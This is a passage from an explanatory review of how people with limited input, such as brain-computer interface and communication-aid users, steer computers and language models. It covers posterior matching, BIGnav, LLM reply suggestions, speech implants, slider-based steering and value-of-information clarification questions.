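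Only one person, the study's first author, steered the swarm with brain signals. He completed 70 trials with simulated robots, ten a day on seven days over three weeks. A trial ended when one formation reached a probability threshold or after 50 inputs. The robots ended in exactly the right formation in 75.7% of trials, whereas chance would give 1.67%. About a third of the trials took 12 inputs or fewer, another third took 13 to 18, and the rest took 19 to 50. He also completed two successful trials with real robots.

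This is a good result given that 21.8% of the inputs were wrong. At that error rate, an input can carry at most 0.24 bits on average, so choosing one of 60 formations, which takes 5.9 bits, would ideally need about 24 inputs. Most trials were shorter because the researchers accepted less certainty. They set the certainty threshold so that trials would average no more than 25 inputs, which they estimated was as many as a person can give before tiring. By the standard formula for such interfaces, 75.7% accuracy amounts to about 3.7 of the 5.9 bits. The process was also slow, at about ten seconds per input, not counting the time the robots needed to move. A trial with 15 inputs therefore lasted at least two and a half minutes.

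Fatigue was probably the main obstacle. The error rate rose during a trial and in the longest ones approached 50%, the rate at which an answer carries no information. In a simulation with the same rising error rate, posterior matching got 74.3% of formations right, close to the real result. On an eighth day, the operator felt he had lost all control and stopped after three trials, in which 53% of the inputs were wrong. The researchers left that day out. Counting those three trials as failures would lower the accuracy to about 73%. The larger problem is that the interface didn't work at all on one day in eight.

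Canal and colleagues also simulated a steady error rate of 10%, which they consider realistic with better equipment and training. Posterior matching did far better than a menu that moves one place forward or back with each input, especially with long lists. It could also control six or more properties at once. A list of 6,561 formations takes only about 4.5 times as many bits to search as a list of seven, but the number of menu steps grows in proportion to the length of the list.

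### Zooming on a map

Posterior matching needs only two answers, but the same logic works with more. *BIGnav* (Bayesian Information Gain navigation), by Liu, D'Oliveira and colleagues (2017), applies it to finding a place on a map. The user can pan in eight directions, zoom in, or click on the target. BIGnav treats each command as evidence about where the user wants to go, rather than simply carrying it out as an ordinary map does. It updates the probability of every place, then jumps to the view from which the next command should be most informative.

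To score a possible view x, the program calculates the expected information gain,

H(Y | x) − H(Y | Θ, x)

where Y is the user's next command and Θ is the target. The first term is high when the program can't predict the command. The second is high when the command would be unpredictable even if the program knew the target, as when the view shows only open sea and the user has to guess which way to go. The best view therefore makes the command hard for the program to predict but easy for the user to choose.

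In one example, 50 islands lie in a row and the user wants island 8. The program starts with 5.64 bits of uncertainty and shows islands 18 to 34, which makes "left", "right" and "zoom in" about equally likely. The user's "left" reduces the uncertainty to 4.65 bits. The program then jumps to islands 9 and 10, then to 4 and 5, and then to 7 and 8, where the user clicks on the target. This search takes four commands, compared with an average of 3.3 over 200 simulated searches.

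In the experiment, 16 people used a mouse to reach a marked target among 50 places, with BIGnav and with ordinary panning and zooming. BIGnav was 24.1% faster on average, but it was slower for the nearest targets and 35.8% faster for the most distant ones. When some places were more likely targets than others and the program knew the probabilities, the advantage for the most distant targets rose to 40%.

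BIGnav reduced the number of commands much more than the time. For the most distant targets, participants needed 5.8 commands with BIGnav and 34.5 without it. The time fell by only about a third, so each BIGnav command took nearly four times as long. The view jumped after every command, and participants had to work out where they were before giving the next one. The method therefore saved input partly by making people look and think more, which suits someone with a slow switch better than someone with a mouse.

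Participants were most frustrated near the end, when BIGnav sometimes moved away from a target already in view because another view was expected to provide more information. One participant wanted to use BIGnav for the long zoom and ordinary controls for the last few steps. Even so, half of the participants preferred BIGnav overall. The experiment is weaker evidence about unreliable signals, since a mouse is reliable. In a calibration test, 90% of pan commands and 95% of zoom commands were correct.

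### Where the method breaks down

Posterior matching finds something the person already has in mind. It doesn't much help someone who wants a "warmer" version of a letter but doesn't know what it should say, because they can't tell whether the right version comes before or after the one on the screen. Liu and colleagues designed BIGnav for users who already know where their target is, either from markers on the screen or from their own knowledge of geography, and did not address searching for something in an unknown place.

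Even when the options have an order, people may make most of their errors when the target is close to the dividing line. *Enhancing Binary Search via Overlapping Partitions* (Buyukkalayci, Karakas et al., 2025) proposes a search in which the two parts of the list overlap, so options near the line remain in the search whichever answer the person gives. More overlap reduces errors but requires more questions.

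The computer can't distinguish a change of mind from a series of errors. In the example with 1,000 options, suppose the person decides after the third answer that they want option 200 instead. The first 500 options now have only 4% of the probability, so it takes five correct answers in a row to bring the median back among them. Changing targets later in the search would take longer, and the computer might reach its threshold for the old target first. BIGnav's model assumes that users always click a target that is ready to be clicked, so any place they pass over at that point drops to a probability of exactly zero, and no later command can raise it.

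The computer can adapt to some changes in the signal. Williamson and colleagues' interface adjusts automatically as the error rate changes, and Canal and colleagues suggest pausing after about 25 inputs to retrain the program that reads the brain signals. Retraining might be necessary because, as trials went on in their recordings, the program became less confident when it was right and, up to about the 25th input, more confident when it was wrong.

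Errors that come in runs are harder to deal with. A sensor may lose contact for several seconds, or a person may give several answers before realising they have misread the target. If 10% of answers are wrong and errors are independent, three answers to the same question will all be wrong only once in 1,000. If one fault affects all three, they may all be wrong once in ten, and the computer will be far too confident in the result. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) shows that a search can still come with a guarantee when errors are partly predictable from earlier ones. The search checks its earlier steps and backs up when a check fails. But the proof requires a limit on how probable any particular sequence of errors can be, and a designer would have to establish that limit for the specific person and device.

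## What is lost when the AI writes the reply and the person only picks it?

Posterior matching searches a list for something the person already has in mind. In many newer communication aids, a language model writes the list of possible replies and the person picks one. This is much faster than spelling, but the person gives up the choice of words. They sometimes also give up the choice of what to say, because picking a roughly suitable reply takes seconds, while spelling one the model didn't propose can take minutes.

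### From likely letters to whole phrases

The P300 speller is a long-established way to type with brain signals without surgery. It shows a grid of characters whose rows and columns flash in random order. When the character the person is attending to flashes, their brain produces an electrical response about 300 milliseconds later, called the P300, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. The row and column that trigger it identify the character. The response is faint, so the grid usually has to flash many times for each selection.

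Language models first helped these spellers by estimating which letter was likely to come next. *ChatBCI* (Hong, Wang and Najafizadeh, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which such a model raised the share of correct selections from 68.1% to 79.6%. Word completion came next, letting the user spell the first few letters and pick the word from a list. In another experiment cited there, this cut the time for a ten-word sentence from 20.2 minutes to 12.4. According to *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, these older models gained little from anything beyond the last few characters. A large language model can use the whole conversation, so it can propose the rest of a sentence or all of it.

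Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication*, applied this to typing by gaze. Their program, SpeakFaster, lets the user type only the first letter of each word. From "ishpitb" and the conversation so far, the model offers five sentences, which might include "I saw him play in the bedroom". If none is right, the user can spell out all or part of any word, and the model guesses again after each letter. If a sentence has just one wrong word, such as "backyard" for "bedroom", the user can select it to see alternatives with the same first letter. The user can write any sentence, in the worst case by spelling out every word.

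In a simulation with an ideal user and sentences of up to ten words, SpeakFaster saved 65.7% of keystrokes, counting every menu selection as a keystroke, while Google's predictive keyboard saved 48.2%. SpeakFaster therefore needed about a third fewer keystrokes than the keyboard (34 versus 52 for every 100 in plain typing). In the abstract, Cai and colleagues write that SpeakFaster saves 57% more actions than predictive keyboards, but in the body of the paper they put the gain at 30–40%, and the two savings rates give 36%. The initials alone were enough for about two-thirds of the sentences when SpeakFaster had the conversation as context, and for about half as many when it didn't.

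Saving keystrokes helps most when each one is slow or tiring. In a pilot study, 19 people who did not use communication aids typed by hand on a mobile device. They saved about as many actions as the simulation predicted, but their overall speed changed little. Two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, typed by gaze and wrote 29–60% faster than with conventional suggestions. Even with slow input, people save a smaller share of time than of keystrokes. *MindChat* (2025), which added a language model to a speller that reads brain responses to flickering characters, reports savings of over 62% of keystrokes but only about 32% of the time.

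A person who types abbreviations still determines much of the sentence. Seven initials can carry up to 33 bits, and picking one of five sentences adds at most 2.3 more. The sentence about the bedroom has 29 characters, so it contains about 29 bits at about 1 bit per character. Real initials carry less than the maximum because some letters are much more common than others, but they still carry a large part of the sentence's information. A person who picks a ready-made reply contributes only the information in that choice.

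### Why characters per minute mislead

ChatBCI is a P300 speller from Rutgers University with 26 keys for letters, four for editing and ten for words suggested by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Seven people tested it. They first copied a sentence they had composed themselves, which took 62% less time and 53% fewer selections than spelling it letter by letter. They then improvised a sentence using the suggestions, saving 81% of keystrokes and writing 8.53 characters per minute.

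The improvised result is harder to interpret because people can save keystrokes simply by writing whatever the suggestions make easy, and the score doesn't show whether they would otherwise have written something else. When people copy a sentence, the target is fixed, so every keystroke saved helps them write what they had already decided to write.

In November 2026 the same laboratory announced a successor, ChatBCI-Assist, which suggests phrases as well as words. Its language model runs on the user's computer, and the researchers trained it further on sample messages about the everyday needs of people with ALS. Shore News Network's *Rutgers Engineers Build AI System That Turns Brain Signals Into Words* gives the example of someone who wants to say "I want water" and might pick "Give me water". The Polish technology magazine CHIP reports that ten healthy participants averaged 19.7 characters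 per minute when copying sentences exactly and 30.7 when they only had to preserve the meaning. Exact copying was nearly twice as fast as with dictionary-based suggestions, and preserving only the meaning was nearly three times as fast. Keeping the exact wording took about 56% more time per character than keeping only the meaning.

CHIP points out that the number of characters can grow faster than the number of choices the person makes. One pick from k phrases conveys at most log₂ k bits, however long the phrases are, and n picks convey at most n log₂ k. Suppose a person takes 20 seconds to pick one of eight phrases, which conveys at most 3 bits. If the phrase is "Give me water", the speed is 39 characters per minute. If the model words the same request as "Could you please bring me a glass of water?", the speed rises to 129. The person still makes one pick in 20 seconds, and the model supplies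 the extra 30 characters.

The same calculation works for ChatBCI's improvised sentences. Saving 81% of selections means making roughly one selection for every five characters, so 8.53 characters per minute is about 1.6 selections per minute. A choice among 40 keys conveys at most 5.3 bits, so the person contributes at most about 0.15 bits per second.

Researchers who build BCIs often report an "information transfer rate" in bits per minute, but this rate doesn't always exclude the model's contribution. Some of the experiments that Hong and colleagues compare calculate it from selections, while others calculate it from characters, which credits the person with letters that the model supplied. ChatBCI's rate rose by 199% in the copying task. But users made 53% fewer selections in 62% less time, which is only about 24% more selections per minute, so most of the increase probably comes from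 the letters that the model added.

It would be more useful to measure how long people take to convey a message they chose before seeing any suggestions, and how often they settle for something only close to it.

### Decoding the person's own words

An implant can avoid the menu by detecting the words that a person is trying to say. UC Davis Health (2026) describes Casey Harrell, a man with ALS whose speech is very hard to understand. In 2023, surgeons implanted 256 electrodes in a part of his brain that coordinates speech. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, report on nearly two years of use at home.

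As Harrell tries to speak, the system estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. Language models then find the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and the system can speak them aloud in a synthetic voice modelled on Harrell's voice before ALS.

The prior can therefore still replace a rare word with a common one, but Harrell chooses the subject, because the prior works from what he tried to say. A model trained on patients' needs would propose sentences like some of his, such as a request to turn on the air conditioning, but it would be much less likely to offer his sentences about a colleague's work plan or the mastery of a skill.

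Harrell produced 183,060 sentences over the study, at an average of 56 words per minute. He had managed 6.3 words per minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 with people who had learned to interpret his speech. If conversation carries 4 bits per word, as Bergey and DeDeo estimated, 56 words per minute is about 3.7 bits per second, or roughly 25 times the ceiling for ChatBCI's improvised sentences, though decoding errors make the true rate lower.

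The study's best-known accuracy figure, 99.2% of words, comes from tests in which Harrell copied sentences from a screen. It shouldn't be read together with his everyday speed:

| Condition | Words per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, with voiced speech | 30.6 | over 99% of words |
| Copying, with silent speech | 49.7 | 96.5% of words |
| Everyday use | 56 | 53.3% of sentences completely right at first |

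Harrell gradually moved from voiced to silent speech (making the movements without sound) because it took less effort. After each sentence he rated the result strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as an error. Of the sentences, 53.3% were right at once, he corrected 12.9%, and he rated 26.1% "mostly correct", meaning at least two-thirds right. The remaining 8% or so were incorrect.

Harrell's average sentence had just under 11 words. If errors were independent, a word accuracy of 99.2% would make about 92% of such sentences completely right, and a word accuracy of about 94% would make 53.3% completely right. The older decoder, which the system used until day 600 after the operation, may explain part of the difference. Card and colleagues also found that fatigue, speaking rate, sentence length and topic affected accuracy, and Harrell often ran several sentences together, which made a perfect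 result less likely.

In the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Harrell gives another explanation for most of the completely incorrect sentences: "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word". He also says that the decoder works much better on sentences longer than three words, because they give it more context. Unusual words and very short sentences are both hard for a system that relies on a prior, for the same reason that improbable text takes longer to write in Dasher.

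Decoded speech also needs a different kind of check than a menu does. One sentence that Harrell rated only mostly correct began "thank you i am expecting other news". A listener might not suspect an error in such plausible English, especially when hearing it in Harrell's own voice. With a menu, the person can read the exact words before choosing them, but none of the options may say what the person wanted to say.

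Typing implants fall between the two. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a system that turns attempted finger movements into letters and uses a predictive language model to correct the text. One participant typed 110 characters (22 words) per minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. Characters per minute is the more informative measure here because the user attempts a movement for each letter.

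The newest implants produce a voice directly. Johnson, in *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing*, reports a delay of 10 milliseconds and, after reanalysis, 94% of words intelligible. At that speed, the system can't wait for the rest of the sentence before deciding what a word was, so a language model has less opportunity to change it. The researchers also restored tone and pitch for a woman who had trained as a singer. A menu of written replies leaves out intonation, which can turn a statement into a question or a joke. Outside experts told Johnson that the work still needs real-time tests and fully implantable devices.

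These systems require brain surgery. Harrell's also has wires through the skin, and care partners spend about 20 minutes a day setting it up. The home study had only one participant. For most people who can't speak, suggestions on a screen are still the more realistic way to communicate faster.

### Do suggestions change what people write and think?

Most of the evidence comes from people who can type without difficulty. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked people to write image captions with different kinds of word suggestions. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words the system had not predicted. Suggestions also made people faster, though fast typists gained less.

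Suggestions can affect opinions too. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, and others had an assistant set up to argue one side. According to 500 independent judges, people with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those without one. Their own opinions, measured in a survey afterwards, also moved in that direction.

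Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found similar shifts in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about other social and political issues. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them didn't prevent the shift.

All these participants could ignore a suggestion and keep typing. At ChatBCI's pace of about 1.6 selections per minute, spelling the 12 characters of "I want water" would take more than seven minutes, while choosing a suggested phrase would take well under one. Suggestions therefore probably influence wording more in communication aids. Their effect on opinions is harder to predict, since someone who can say very little may think more carefully about each message. The opinion experiments also used deliberately one-sided assistants, whereas designers of communication aids have no reason to make them promote social media.

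The AI's suggestions can be biased towards certain kinds of message. A model trained on requests for water or help makes such requests quicker to produce than complaints, jokes or arguments. Over time, the people around the user may hear mostly requests and conclude that this is all the user wants to talk about. If the system then learns from past choices, it may suggest requests even more often.

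### Speed, voice and authorship

In *"The less I type, the better"* (2023), Valencia, Cave and colleagues had 12 people who use communication aids try live suggestions from a language model. The participants used the suggestions to extend short replies, answer questions about their lives and ask for help. They thought the suggestions could save time as well as physical and mental effort, but they wanted the phrases to reflect their own style and preferences.

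The three tasks differ in how much the person has to lose. The person usually loses little when the model expands "yes" into a polite reply, but can lose more when it answers a question about their childhood, because the model may lack the facts and can then only produce something plausible.

Harrell cares a great deal about exact words, but he told the researchers that he turns off the sentence rating, one of his checks, when he needs to talk very quickly in an emergency or when his chair is too far from the eye tracker. He estimates that this affects less than 1% of his sentences. He preferred the implant to his other options, and PsyPost's *Unprecedented brain implant allows paralyzed man to completely control his computer* quotes him as saying that it lets him communicate "more in my natural way of communicating" than any other technology.

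A person who prefers speed may still care about authorship. Conversations move on, and a well-worded joke that arrives two minutes late may no longer be funny. Someone who picks a stock reply in time can influence the conversation more than someone who is still spelling out an original one.

A person can be responsible for a sentence they didn't compose. Politicians deliver speeches that others have written, and people sign cards with printed messages. A printed greeting is still sincere if the signer read it and could have chosen another card. A pick from a menu expresses what a person means to the extent that they could have refused every option without too much difficulty.

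This matters most when listeners rely on the answer. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient's pain is bearable, and the AI offers "It's fine, thank you", "Much better today" and "I can manage". A patient who wants to say that the pain is worse at night may pick the third option because spelling that out would take longer than the visit. The doctor hears a clear answer and can't tell that the patient settled for it.

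Cognixion (2026), which makes a wearable BCI, is recruiting 30 adults with ALS for a trial in which they will use three communication aids at home for 12 weeks: their own eye-tracking tablet and two versions of the company's system. The main outcome is how much time they voluntarily spend with each, which is a better test of usefulness than characters per minute. However, the aids differ in hardware as well as AI features, so the result may not show how people feel about suggested replies in particular.

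### Making it easier to say something else

The simplest remedy is an option that rejects every reply on the menu. It prevents a forced choice and gives the model useful evidence. If the menu contains the wanted reply two times out of three, choosing "none of these" conveys about 1.6 bits. The model can then propose replies that differ from the rejected ones, but if it only rewords them, the person's selection is wasted.

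Letter-by-letter spelling lets a person say anything, and both SpeakFaster and ChatBCI-Assist keep it available. But it may be of little use in a live conversation for someone who needs half a minute per letter. Being able to correct part of a suggestion and keep the rest helps more.

Harrell's system gradually gave him more control over corrections. At first, he corrected a sentence by choosing among the five most likely versions. The researchers later let him replace individual words, then insert and delete words, and finally use a full on-screen keyboard for things like website addresses. Harrell said that when he starts correcting a sentence, he can almost always fix a word or two, but he still gets the whole sentence right only about 30–40% of the time.

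Cai and colleagues' simulation suggests that repairing a word is worthwhile when it is the only wrong one. Offering alternatives only in that case raised keystroke savings from 64.0% to 65.7%. Starting repairs when two words were wrong reduced the savings to 64.7%, so at that point it was better to spell a little more and have the model predict again.

Another remedy is to offer replies that differ in meaning. A model that simply lists its most probable sentences may fill the menu with versions of the same answer. Suppose that a friend asks, "Shall I visit tonight?", and the model assigns these probabilities:

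| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes, please come." | 35% |
| "Yes, that would be lovely." | 25% |
| "Sure, come over." | 20% |
| "No, I'm too tired." | 12% |
| "Could you come tomorrow?" | 8% |

A menu of the three most probable replies contains only acceptances. A person who wants to accept supplies about 1.5 bits by picking one, but those bits determine only the wording, and a person who wants to refuse can't. A menu with one acceptance, the refusal and the request for tomorrow lets the person give any of the three answers. Picking from this menu supplies only about 0.9 bits on average, but all of that information is about whether the friend should come.

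The second menu gives the person less control over tone. A designer can restore that control by offering different wordings after the person chooses an answer, but this requires a second selection. People in a hurry could skip this step and accept the model's wording. Either way, the menu has to include the answer the person wants. If it doesn't include "Only if you bring the dog", the person will need a quick way to reject the menu and spell at least one word.

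## How can a few controls or picks steer a language model?

A person can pick a reply to a friend from a short menu, but a report, a picture or a data analysis has too many possible versions for that. Getting a first draft usually takes little effort. Revising it is harder because the user has to describe each change in words, even when they only want the text a little shorter or less eager. One participant in a recent experiment asked a chatbot for half the length, got a fifth, and could only try to recover some of the lost text by adding more adverbs to the request.

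### Sliders from the user's own words

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* to test Malleable Prompting, which turns the preferences in a written request into controls. Say the user asks for a funny blog post in three paragraphs that compares the price and hardware of two phones and includes a table. "Funny" becomes a slider, "three paragraphs" a counter, "price and hardware" a menu, and the table an on-off switch. The user can turn any other phrase into a control, and the program can suggest preferences to add.

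Menus and counters simply replace words in the request. A slider acts on the model's choice of words. Before writing each token, a language model gives every possible token x a probability. The program calculates these probabilities with and without "funny" in the request, and takes the difference:

F(x) = log p(x | with "funny") − log p(x | without)

It then adds a multiple of that difference to the version without "funny", and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1:

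log p(x | without) + λF(x)

The slider sets λ between 0 and 3. At 0 the word "funny" has no effect, at 1 it has its normal effect, and above 1 the program exaggerates that effect. Suppose a joking word has a probability of 1% without "funny" and 4% with it. If the probabilities of all other words shrink in proportion, the joking word's probability rises to about 15% at λ = 2 and 41% at λ = 3.

A simpler method is to write a setting such as "formality: 2/7" into the request. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate texts from both methods on a seven-point scale. Raising the setting by one point raised the rating by 0.61 points with their method and by 0.32 with the written setting. A perfectly calibrated control would raise it by 1. The model's ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings.

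In the user study, 12 people who used language models daily tried to reproduce target texts, once with the controls and once through ordinary chat with the same model. Each target had four required features, such as a formal tone or a bullet-point format. Participants got 3.61 of the four right with the controls and 3.31 with chat. The gain was statistically significant but small, since chat already got most features right. Participants' ratings of whether they could get closer to the output they wanted differed much more, at 6.42 out of 7 for the controls and 3.58 for chat. But eight of the 12 often preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks, where setting up controls was extra work.

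Microsoft's *Promptions* applies a similar idea to chat. A language model generates buttons and checkboxes based on the user's request, and the answer changes as the user clicks them. In the underlying research, participants preferred these generated options to a fixed set.

### Sliders from differences between drafts

People often can't name what is wrong with a draft until they see an alternative. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, therefore look for useful sliders in the ways the model's own drafts differ:

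1. The model writes 30 drafts in response to the same request.
2. For each draft, the program averages the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while writing) into one long list.
3. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds up to three directions in which these lists vary most.
4. A second language model compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and gives the direction a name.
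5. When the user moves a slider, the model writes a new draft while the program pushes its activations in that direction.

The sliders were Urgency, Formality and Directness for an urgent message asking colleagues to help fix a crash, and Vividness, Sensory and Dissonance for a description of a thunderstorm.

Sixteen people revised five drafts with the sliders and the same five by typing instructions to the same model. They took 3.22 minutes per draft with the sliders and 5.72 with typing. Their median effort rating was 2 out of 7 with the sliders and 6 with typing, and they felt about equally successful with both. All 16 wanted to adjust the qualities on the sliders, but 15 said they would not have thought to request those changes in a prompt. One participant wanted the storm in a draft to feel more uncomfortable but could not describe the effect, and liked the Dissonance slider.

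The sliders took less effort, but participants disagreed about whether they gave more control. Nine felt more in control with the sliders and seven with typing, and they split evenly on which they would use for their own writing. DimSteer also accepts typed instructions, but the researchers had told participants to rely on the sliders in the slider half of the study, so people might have liked the full program better. However, no independent judges compared the finished texts, so some of the time saved may reflect people settling for whatever the sliders could do.

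It is also unclear how much the 30 drafts contribute. Mallavarapu and Gu showed eight other people DimSteer's slider names next to names a commercial chatbot suggested for the same requests. The participants chose DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons but found individual names from both sources useful more than 80% of the time. Asking a chatbot for slider names may provide much of the benefit, though nobody in this comparison moved a slider.

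### Picking from results

A user can also steer by choosing among results, as in Loom, a text interface by the pseudonymous AI researcher Janus. According to *preface to simulacra and simulators*, the user enters a prompt, the model writes a chosen number of continuations of a chosen length, and the user sifts through these branches. Continuing from one branch produces further branches, so the text grows as a tree. One of Loom's views shows the continuations as blocks, and clicking on a block zooms in on it, much as in Dasher.

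If a model offers four continuations of 20 words at each step, a user can produce a 200-word text with ten picks. The picks convey at most 20 bits, but the user has to read 800 words to make them, which takes more than three minutes at 238 words a minute. This is a poor way to write something the user could dictate, but it suits a writer who is looking for ideas.

Loom uses the user's pick to decide where the text continues. Preferential Bayesian optimisation also uses the pick to update a model of the user's taste. Unlike posterior matching, preferential Bayesian optimisation doesn't need the options to be in a known order, because the user only has to say which one comes closest to what they want.

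Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, give the example of someone who wants a picture of the street where they grew up. Once words have brought the picture fairly close, the person may be unable to describe what is still wrong, but can tell which of several new pictures is nearer. Their program, MultiBO, gives every possible picture x an unknown satisfaction score f(x) and assumes that similar pictures have similar scores. It then repeats a cycle:

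1. Show the user four pictures.
2. Treat the user's pick as evidence about the scores. The probability of picking picture w is assumed to be exp(f_w) / Σ exp(f_j), where the sum covers all four.
3. Use Bayes' rule to update the estimated score of every picture, including those the user has not seen.
4. Find the picture with the highest expected improvement, E[max(f(x) − f*, 0)], where f* is the best score so far. Build the next four from pictures between this one and the current best, with some random variation.

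The formula in step 2 allows for imperfect choices. If one picture has a score of 1 and the others 0, the user picks it 48% of the time, so a single odd pick does not rule anything out. Expected improvement favours pictures that may be much better than the current best, even when the program is unsure about them.

Fifty rounds provide at most 100 bits, far too few to specify a picture from scratch. MultiBO therefore keeps the prompt and uses the picks to control only a limited set of changes, such as shifting, stretching and bending the model's internal representation of the picture.

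To test the program, a person chose a target image and a similar starting image, then steered from the starting image towards the target for 50 rounds. Thirty volunteers judged which of several methods had come closest. MultiBO had a win rate of 71%. The runner-up, with 32%, was the same program with an automatic similarity measure in place of the person. The person's picks worked better than a formula with direct access to the target. But the person was aiming at an actual image, and someone working from a childhood memory would probably choose less consistently.

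Rajagopalan and colleagues also varied the number of pictures per round. The distance from the target (lower is better) was 0.68 with pairs, 0.55 with sets of four, 0.54 with sets of six and 0.64 with sets of ten. In theory, sets of ten should have done best, because a pick from ten can convey 3.3 bits and a pick from four only 2. The researchers think people choose less reliably when they have too many options. Progress also stalled when all the pictures in a set were about equally good or bad, because the pick then gave little information about what the person wanted.

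### Editing the steps of an analysis

Users can easily judge style from the result, but a data analysis can look fine and still be wrong because of an assumption they never saw. Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, built two systems that show these assumptions and let users edit them. The stepwise system divides the task into small steps. For each step, it lists its assumptions and planned actions, waits for the user to edit them, and runs the code before continuing. The phasewise system covers the whole task in three phases: assumptions about the data and the desired output, then a plan, then the code.

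The researchers compared both systems with a chat interface that solved the whole task at once and took follow-up instructions. Eighteen people with data analysis experience did two tasks with each system. Every task contained two traps. For example, to find the five highest-rated products by Nivea, the system had to recognise several Nivea sub-brands and clean up the ratings column. Without help, the AI had failed every task in ten test runs on each system.

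| | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not completed, out of 36 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Hints needed | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Average time per completed task | 9.1 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 11.0 minutes |

Participants felt significantly more in control with the two editable systems and found it easier to step in and to check the work. However, the differences in hints and time were not statistically significant, and too few tasks were left uncompleted to compare the systems on completion. Participants needed hints when they declared a task finished while errors remained, which happened in 31 of the 108 attempts. They needed the fewest with the stepwise system, and with so few people the study could have missed a real benefit. Still, feeling in control is weak evidence that a person has caught the errors.

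The editable systems also had problems. Changing an early step regenerated everything after it and erased edits to later steps, so some participants avoided going back. The phasewise system showed so much information that people felt significantly more overwhelmed than with chat. Several wanted to see a result first and then correct it, rather than approve assumptions before they could judge the effects.

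### What the controls leave out

Structured controls make steering more precise but limit the user to options that the designer or the model provided. Three sliders with seven positions each give 343 combinations, or 8.4 bits. A typed instruction of 100 characters carries about 100 bits and lets the user ask for anything, including a change nobody foresaw. But typing it takes a typical person over 20 seconds, and the model may misjudge what "slightly less formal" means.

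This limit matters most when the AI has misunderstood the task. A model that has overlooked Nivea's sub-brands won't list them among its assumptions, so the user has to notice the omission and type a new assumption, just as they would in chat. DimSteer has a similar limit, because a quality that is the same in all 30 drafts can't become a slider. If all the drafts are equally too cheerful, the panel may offer no way to change that.

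Structure doesn't always reduce effort either. Editing a list of assumptions requires the user to write a useful change, while moving a slider only requires them to recognise one. One participant in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study knew what the AI should consider but worried about giving it the right structure. In chat, they felt less self-critical and could leave the AI to figure it out.

Most of these programs therefore let users add their own words. In DimSteer, users can name a quality and get a slider for it, which five of the 16 participants did. Five of the 12 in Zhang and colleagues' study typed in preferences that the controls didn't cover. Pointing can also replace part of an instruction. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2024) let people select words or shapes and type a short command, such as "synonym", that applied only to the selection. On editing tasks, participants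 were 50% faster than with ChatGPT and wrote 72% shorter prompts.

### When is a question worth asking?

A system can also find out what the user wants by asking. The user can ignore a slider, but a question takes up their time even if the answer doesn't matter. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a rule from decision theory under which the system asks only if the expected improvement from the answer is greater than the burden of asking.

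Let b(θ) be the probability that the user wants θ, and let U(θ, a) be how good action a would be in that case. If the system acts now, the best it can expect is

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

Each possible answer y to a question q would change the probabilities to b_y and might change the best action. The value of the question is the average result after an answer, minus the result of acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

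The system asks the question with the highest value, provided that this exceeds the cost of asking, and then repeats the calculation.

Suppose an AI agent is about to answer an invitation for a user. It could ask whether the reply should be formal or informal, which it considers equally likely, or whether the user is accepting, which it considers 80% likely. The user would give up ten seconds to avoid the wrong tone, and five minutes to avoid sending the wrong answer and having to apologise. Either question takes 15 seconds to read and answer.

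| | "Formal or informal?" | "Are you accepting?" |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the answer | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| Chance that the agent's best guess is wrong | 50% | 20% |
| Cost of a wrong guess | 10 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Value of the question | 5 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Value minus the time to answer | −10 seconds | 45 seconds |

The agent should ask only whether the user is accepting, even though asking about tone would yield more information. A system that tried only to reduce its uncertainty would ask about tone first.

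The rule depends on the agent's probabilities. If the agent wrongly believed that the user accepts 97% of invitations, it would value the second question at nine seconds and not ask it. A user who refuses more often than the agent expects would then get fewer chances to refuse.

In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated cooking tasks where the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, while a model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Giving a model more time to reason did not by itself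 have this effect. On a separate question-answering test, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications at its higher reasoning settings. All the users in these experiments were language models, which don't get tired of answering. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let the simulated users correct an answer after seeing it. Their method then asked fewer questions, and users gave fewer clarifications in total, counting both answers and corrections. The invitation example shows why. If the agent displays its draft before sending it, and the user can change "yes" to "no" in ten seconds, a wrong guess wastes ten seconds instead of 300. Asking whether the user is accepting would then save only two seconds on average, so the agent should write the draft without asking. But this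 assumes the user notices every wrong draft. If they miss half of them, a wrong guess wastes 155 seconds on average and asking would save 31, so the agent should ask.

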